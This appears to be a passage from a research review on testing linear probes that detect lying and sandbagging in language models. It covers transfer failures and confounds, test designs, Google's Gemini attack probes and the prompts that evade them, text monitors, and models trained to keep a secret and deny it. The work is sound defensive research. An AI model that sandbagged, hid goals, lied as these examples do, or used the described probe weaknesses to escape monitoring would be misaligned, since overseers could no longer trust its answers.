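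Simpler ways of choosing components failed. Keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using all the activations. Keeping the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the new data did worse than guessing on sandbagging, even though this method also needed labels. A component can separate the replies in both datasets but in opposite directions, so the weight the probe learned from role-play can have the wrong sign for the new data.

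The language model that chose components without those labels recovered only part of the gain. It never rated a component above 6 out of 10, and it sometimes rejected useful ones. For example, it gave a 3 to a component that seemed to contrast talk of medical leave with talk of projects, although the search with labels had chosen that component for both datasets.

The search found a set of about 14 components, out of 100, that worked for insider trading and another of about 14 that worked for sandbagging. The two sets shared only three components, compared with about two expected by chance. The small overlap could mean that the two kinds of deception have little in common. It could also arise because the search stopped at the first good set it found, when different sets can work almost equally well.

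### Why did role-play probes rank sandbagging backwards?

An independent replication tested role-play probes on five small Llama and Gemma models. All five probes usually scored honest replies higher than sandbagged ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Flipping the scores would give a fairly good detector, but a developer would need labeled examples of sandbagging to know to flip them.

The reversal isn't a fixed property of these models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest score, 0.157, but the subspace study got 0.606 with the same model and the same two kinds of data, using a deeper layer and a different selection of replies.

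Format is one possible cause, since the role-playing data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple choice. In a follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the same researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a short standard sentence that kept only the chosen answer. This raised the score from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole reply, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 for a probe that used only the last four tokens. The effect of format depended on which tokens the probe used, and changing the format did not make either probe useful.

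Topic may matter more. Most of the sandbagged replies answered questions about hazardous subjects, while most of the honest ones answered general-knowledge questions. Classifying replies only by which collection the question came from would give an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that responded to the subject could therefore score close to 0 or 1 on this test without detecting sandbagging.

### Is deception one property?

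Natarajan and colleagues have a different explanation for why probes transfer poorly. They argue that deception covers several behaviors, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, so we shouldn't expect one probe to detect them all. Kumar also concluded from poor transfer between datasets that models represent different kinds of deception differently.

Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of 16 types of deception. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe trained for that type was among the three best on its test set, where about three would be expected by chance. Matching a probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but not consistently. The probes for six of the types, including evasion and forgery, gave scores with an average correlation of 0.85 on the same replies. They acknowledge that their probes may partly detect an intention to deceive that many types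 share.

A confound explains one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples at least as well. A model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation truthfully answers a question about faulty software. The probe with the original prompts flagged the answer as deceptive, while one trained on overt lies did not. They suggest that the first probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That is close to the confound that von Klinski and colleagues exposed with their compliance test.

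Some deception involves no false statement, so it lacks what a lie detector is built to detect. If a buyer asks whether a car has been in any accidents and the seller replies that it has never broken down, the reply may be true and still deceive the buyer. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, and that probes trained on true and false statements are significantly worse at detecting this than at detecting lies. Removing confounds from the training statements wouldn't help, because the misleading replies are not false.

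Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth signals coexist. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. These probes worked on one another's data but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. Yet one linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. A single direction may therefore work for two datasets even when probes transfer poorly between them.

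However, the success of the combined probe doesn't prove that deception is one property. Suppose one kind of lie changes only the first of two activations, so that **D** = (3, 0), and another changes only the second, so that **D** = (0, 3). A probe trained on either kind scores 0.983 on that kind and 0.5 on the other, by the earlier formula. A probe with weights (1, 1) scores 0.933 on both, even though the two kinds change different activations. Ying and colleagues also say that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

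### What would tell the two explanations apart?

A probe for an unrelated property can score far below the expected 0.5 by chance, so a low score doesn't by itself show a confound. When Al Zami and colleagues tried random directions on Llama's denials of knowledge, about one in 40 scored above 0.926. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so about one in 40 should also score below 0.074.

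Testing transfer in both directions is more informative. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied instructed lies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and spontaneous ones, which it told because the situation gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on the instructed ones, while the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on the spontaneous ones. The two kinds of deception must therefore share something that a probe can use.

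The difference between the scores fits the confound explanation. In the instructed data, the prompt determined the label, while in the spontaneous data another language model judged each reply, so the prompt was a less reliable cue. But when Luikham trained probes on instructed replies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, they recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, so these finer distinctions did not transfer.

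A direct test would need several kinds of deception, each with honest and deceptive replies matched for prompt, topic and wording. In some cases, obeying the prompt would require lying. Researchers would train a probe on all but one kind and test it on the kind left out, then repeat this with unmatched data. If confounds cause probes to fail on new kinds of deception, matching should greatly improve performance on the kind left out. If deception is several properties, the probe trained on matched data should still fail on that kind, even though a probe trained directly on it succeeds.

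Al Zami and colleagues' experiment with pooled datasets comes closest, but they did not match the pooled data in these ways. Either explanation could therefore account for their probe's weakness on denials of knowledge.

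## How should a behavioral probe be tested before anyone relies on it?

Suppose a company wants a linear probe to catch its office assistant lying about documents it has read. A delivery record lists May 3 as the date a shipment left. A user asks for the date, and the assistant answers either "May 3" or "May 8." Hollinsworth and colleagues call the second answer a contextual falsehood, because it contradicts a fact established earlier in the conversation. Anyone can check the answers against the record, so these labels are about as reliable as deception labels get.

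The first four tests below adapt methods from authorship research. The last two measure whether the probe would be useful in practice.

| Test | Size | Failure it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross truth with instruction, format and style | 8,000 replies | The probe follows a template or an instruction to lie | Many replies are ones the model would rarely give |
| Match lies with similar honest replies | 900 more honest replies | The probe flags fiction, mistakes or denials of knowledge | People have to check the examples |
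| Hold out whole kinds of change | 5,000 replies | The probe copes only with the kinds of change in its training data | Writing and translating new examples |
| Train a rival on the confounds alone | No new replies | A shortcut is enough to pass the test | Almost nothing |
| Apply a fixed threshold to ordinary use | 3,000 conversations | The probe ranks well but raises too many false alarms | Access to users' conversations |
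| Add the probe to a monitor that reads text | About 300 lies | The probe catches only what the text already reveals | Running a second language model |

### Crossing and matching

The crossed test starts with 100 documents, each with a true and a false answer. Each answer appears under two instructions, one calling for the truth and one for a lie. Writing each of these combinations in four formats (chat, multiple choice, email and a filled-in form) and five writing styles gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 80 versions per document, or 8,000 replies. The test extends the design of *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which crossed a prompt's purpose with its format.

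There are 40 combinations of instruction, format and style, each with 100 true and 100 false answers. Within one combination, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 if the probe's real AUROC is 0.9, and about 0.08 if it is 0.5, or chance. These margins are small enough to detect a probe that ranks answers backwards in one format, but not to choose between two good probes.

The true and false answers differ only in the disputed fact, so topic can't separate them. But a probe could pass this test and still flag honest replies that resemble lies. The company should therefore add short stories, honest denials of knowledge, and answers that are wrong because the document is wrong. If a probe flags none of *n* such replies, we can be 95% confident that the real rate of false alarms is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% for each kind of reply therefore takes 300 replies of that kind with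 no false alarms.

### Holding out whole kinds of change

Kumar trained probes on some styles and tested them on others. A harder test leaves a whole kind of variation out of training. The company could train one probe without any personas and test it on 15, train another only in English and test it on ten other languages, and train a third only on chat and test it on the other formats. With 100 truthful and 100 false answers for each persona and language, the persona test needs 3,000 replies and the language test needs 2,000. The format test needs no new replies because the crossed data already covers the formats.

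The number of personas matters more than the number of questions per persona, because answers in the same persona tend to succeed or fail together. With *n* questions in total and *m* per persona, the test is worth about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent questions, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between personas. von Klinski and colleagues used 15 personas with about 100 questions each. If ρ is 0.1, those 1,500 questions are worth about 138 independent ones. Doubling the questions per persona would raise this only to 144, while doubling the number of personas would raise it to 275.

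Even a perfect record on a few personas is weak evidence about others. If a probe works on all *k* personas tested, it could fail on up to 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) of the rest, again with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 18% for 15 personas, and reducing it to 5% would take 59. The calculation assumes that the tested personas are a random sample of those the assistant will adopt, which is optimistic.

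Testing on a held-out benchmark can change which probe looks best. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained safety probes on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, using nine language models. In ordinary testing, a simple method based on differences between class averages did worse than the best single-layer probe on every model, but on the held-out benchmarks it did better in 46 of 63 comparisons.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) uses a series of increasingly difficult tests for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. The easiest trains and tests a probe on the same dataset. The hardest trains it on a single dataset for a different task from the one used in testing. A series like this helps show how large a change the probe can handle.

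### A rival that sees only the confounds

For each reply, the rival classifier gets the instruction and the reply's words, format, style and length, but not the document. It can't check the answer, so it should score about 0.5 on the crossed data.

Researchers should run the rival, which uses only the suspected confounds, on both the training and the test data. If it scores high on the training data, the probe had a shortcut available. If it also scores high on the test data, the probe could have succeeded there by using that shortcut, so its success proves little. One successful rival was Al Zami and colleagues' rule that checked only for denials of knowledge. This comparison can't rule out confounds that the rival doesn't use.

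### Google's probes for harmful requests

Google has tested probes on several kinds of change at once, though these probes were meant to detect harmful requests rather than deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in its products.

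They trained each probe from 100 random starting points, then used separate validation data to choose the best version and set its threshold. The test data included harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The table compares the share of attacks missed by two of the probes with the share missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the requests as text.

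| Kind of attack | Kind in training data? | Linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid in stories | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

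The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. A 1,000-token attack would make up about a thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the attack. It handled long prompts without training on any, which shows that changing the probe can sometimes remove the need for more varied training data.

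Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms. Another probe caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A test on a kind of change held out from training therefore needs both positive and negative examples.

Averages can hide such failures. The linear probe missed 99% of one kind of attack, yet its overall error was only 6.2% because false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. That weighting may suit a product where attacks are rare, but developers should also report results for each kind of attack separately.

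Another solution, training on long prompts, cut the share of long attacks that one type of probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

### Text the model didn't write

Testing a probe on both true and false answers under each instruction requires some unusual replies, such as a lie from a model told to be honest. Researchers usually have to insert these replies, as von Klinski and colleagues did when they put true answers after persona prompts. The probe may then react to words the model would not have chosen. If researchers insert only the false answers, that reaction will look like lie detection.

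Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on text that the model did not produce. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* cites their work as evidence that probes can be unreliable on new data.

A probe trained on inserted text can still work. Almost all of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training text came from other models, yet their probes worked on agents' own actions. Where they used replies that models had written in context, they added inserted ones too, so that a reply's source would not predict its label. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages.

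The company could do something similar by sampling answers repeatedly and keeping the unusual ones. Kumar's models often answered correctly when told to lie, so the company might collect enough of those answers. Unprompted lies would be much rarer, so it would probably have to insert most of them. It should report the results for inserted and natural replies separately.

### What does the probe add to reading the text?

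A probe that passes all these tests could still be useless if a language model reading the conversation would catch the same lies. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared a monitor that sees the probe's scores for each token with one that doesn't. They called the difference in performance the black-to-white performance boost, and found "weak but encouraging" boosts from existing deception probes.

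How much a probe adds to a text monitor depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of lies and the probe catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of lies. If the probe catches only lies that the monitor also catches, it adds nothing, and 20% of lies still go undetected.

Testing the monitor with and without the probe on the same lies reduces the number of lies needed. Suppose adding the probe corrects the monitor's decision on 7% of lies and makes it wrong on 2%, at the same rate of false alarms. About 280 lies would give an 80% chance of detecting this five-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

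Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with text monitors. In BashArena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.980, and the best monitor that read only the agents' actions had 0.976. But that comparison doesn't show how well a probe and a monitor would work together. The monitors also couldn't read the agents' reasoning. For the SHADE-Arena comparison, the researchers left out commercial models such as Opus 5.5 because those models blocked too many requests.

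A probe can be worth using because it lowers costs, even when its accuracy alone wouldn't justify it. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as Gemini alone and made fewer errors, although the margins of error overlapped.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that several lines of research found less benefit than hoped from a model's internals when the transcript already settled the answer. This is a problem for the office test because the document that makes the labels reliable also lets a text monitor check the answers. The probe would be most useful for lies that nothing in the conversation exposes, but those are the hardest to label.

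### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to create lies of that kind with reliable labels. They trained 13 models to keep a secret, such as deliberately doing badly on math questions in English. The models acknowledged the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. The researchers discarded examples where the reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

A model might learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief, so the researchers also tested some of the secrets on new tasks. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine adjective. Models trained to believe they knew the user's gender acted on that belief in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with another. On 94% of new math questions, the math models reasoned about underperforming. By contrast, an earlier model from other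 researchers, trained to believe the user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe lost less accuracy, with its median balanced accuracy falling from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on the trained models. The same probe scored 0.85 when a prompt gave an ordinary model the gender secret, so training the secret into the model seems to have made the lie harder to detect.

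A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. The test sets were also small. The math set had 50 questions that should produce lies and 50 that should not, so the error rate on either half has a margin of up to 14 percentage points.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have since trained probes that they describe as highly effective in this setting. In their test with identical denials, a threshold set on familiar data caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

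### What if nobody knows which replies are lies?

Authorship researchers usually know who wrote their texts, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that there are no comparably reliable labels for strategic deception. A model deceives strategically when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a reply counts as strategic deception therefore depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which nobody can observe directly.

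Misleading behavior can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead isn't reasoning about what its predator believes, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

Second, the model may be role-playing. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House. In its response, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture before assuring the President that everything was secure, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

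Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, Gemini usually kept saying so even after the user told it to stop role-playing. With the MASK prompts, the same request almost always made it drop the role. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its answer was a mistake rather than a lie.

If a probe detects statements the model knows are false, rather than deceptive intent, researchers don't have to establish the model's motive, but they still have to establish what it believes. Training a secret into the model doesn't solve this. As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, proving that a model holds a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so their tests can include only lies that some method can already expose.

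Existing labels may contain many errors. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about hazardous subjects under pressure. It disputed 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If a share *a* of the supposed lies are honest, a share *b* of the supposedly honest answers are lies, and the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class, then

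measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*)(real AUROC − 0.5).

If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would score only 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77 on this dataset. A probe that scored much higher would probably be detecting whatever caused the labeling errors.

Random errors like these shrink the difference in AUROC between two probes but don't change which one's real AUROC is higher. Detecting the smaller difference would take roughly 1/0.53² ≈ 3.6 times as many examples. Systematic errors are worse because they can change which probe scores higher. If researchers label all role-play as lying, a probe that detects role-play will beat one that detects lies.

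Some tests hardly depend on labels. Researchers can rewrite a reply in another style or format and check whether the probe's decision changes. They don't need to know whether the reply was a lie, as long as the rewrite doesn't change that. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on the share of changed decisions is at most about four percentage points. *Latent Undertow* studied a similar change, ordinary typos, and found that a typo strongly shifts the activations at the affected token but that the effect fades quickly. Such a test can expose a bad probe, but it can't show that a probe detects lies.

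The rival classifier also works when the labels are wrong, because it tests whether the confounds predict those labels. The false-alarm test works too if lies are rare in ordinary use. If the probe flags 1% of 3,000 conversations and at most 0.1% of the 3,000 contain a lie, the false-alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points of sampling error.

The crossed and held-out tests still work for contextual falsehoods, where a document or another part of the conversation establishes the truth. For strategic deception, they can't yet show what share of lies a probe catches. A probe that works on the company's delivery records may fail on a model that is hiding a goal, and the company would have few trustworthy examples to test this with.

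Smith and colleagues suggest testing lie detectors in games where lying sometimes helps a player win. Researchers would give the detector to one of two equally skilled players and see whether that player won more often, so they wouldn't need to label individual statements. Detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60% would take about 200 games. But games have confounds too. In Werewolf, the players who secretly have a hostile role have the most reason to lie, so a detector could help its owner win by recognizing the role rather than the lies. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the detector on related games and variations.
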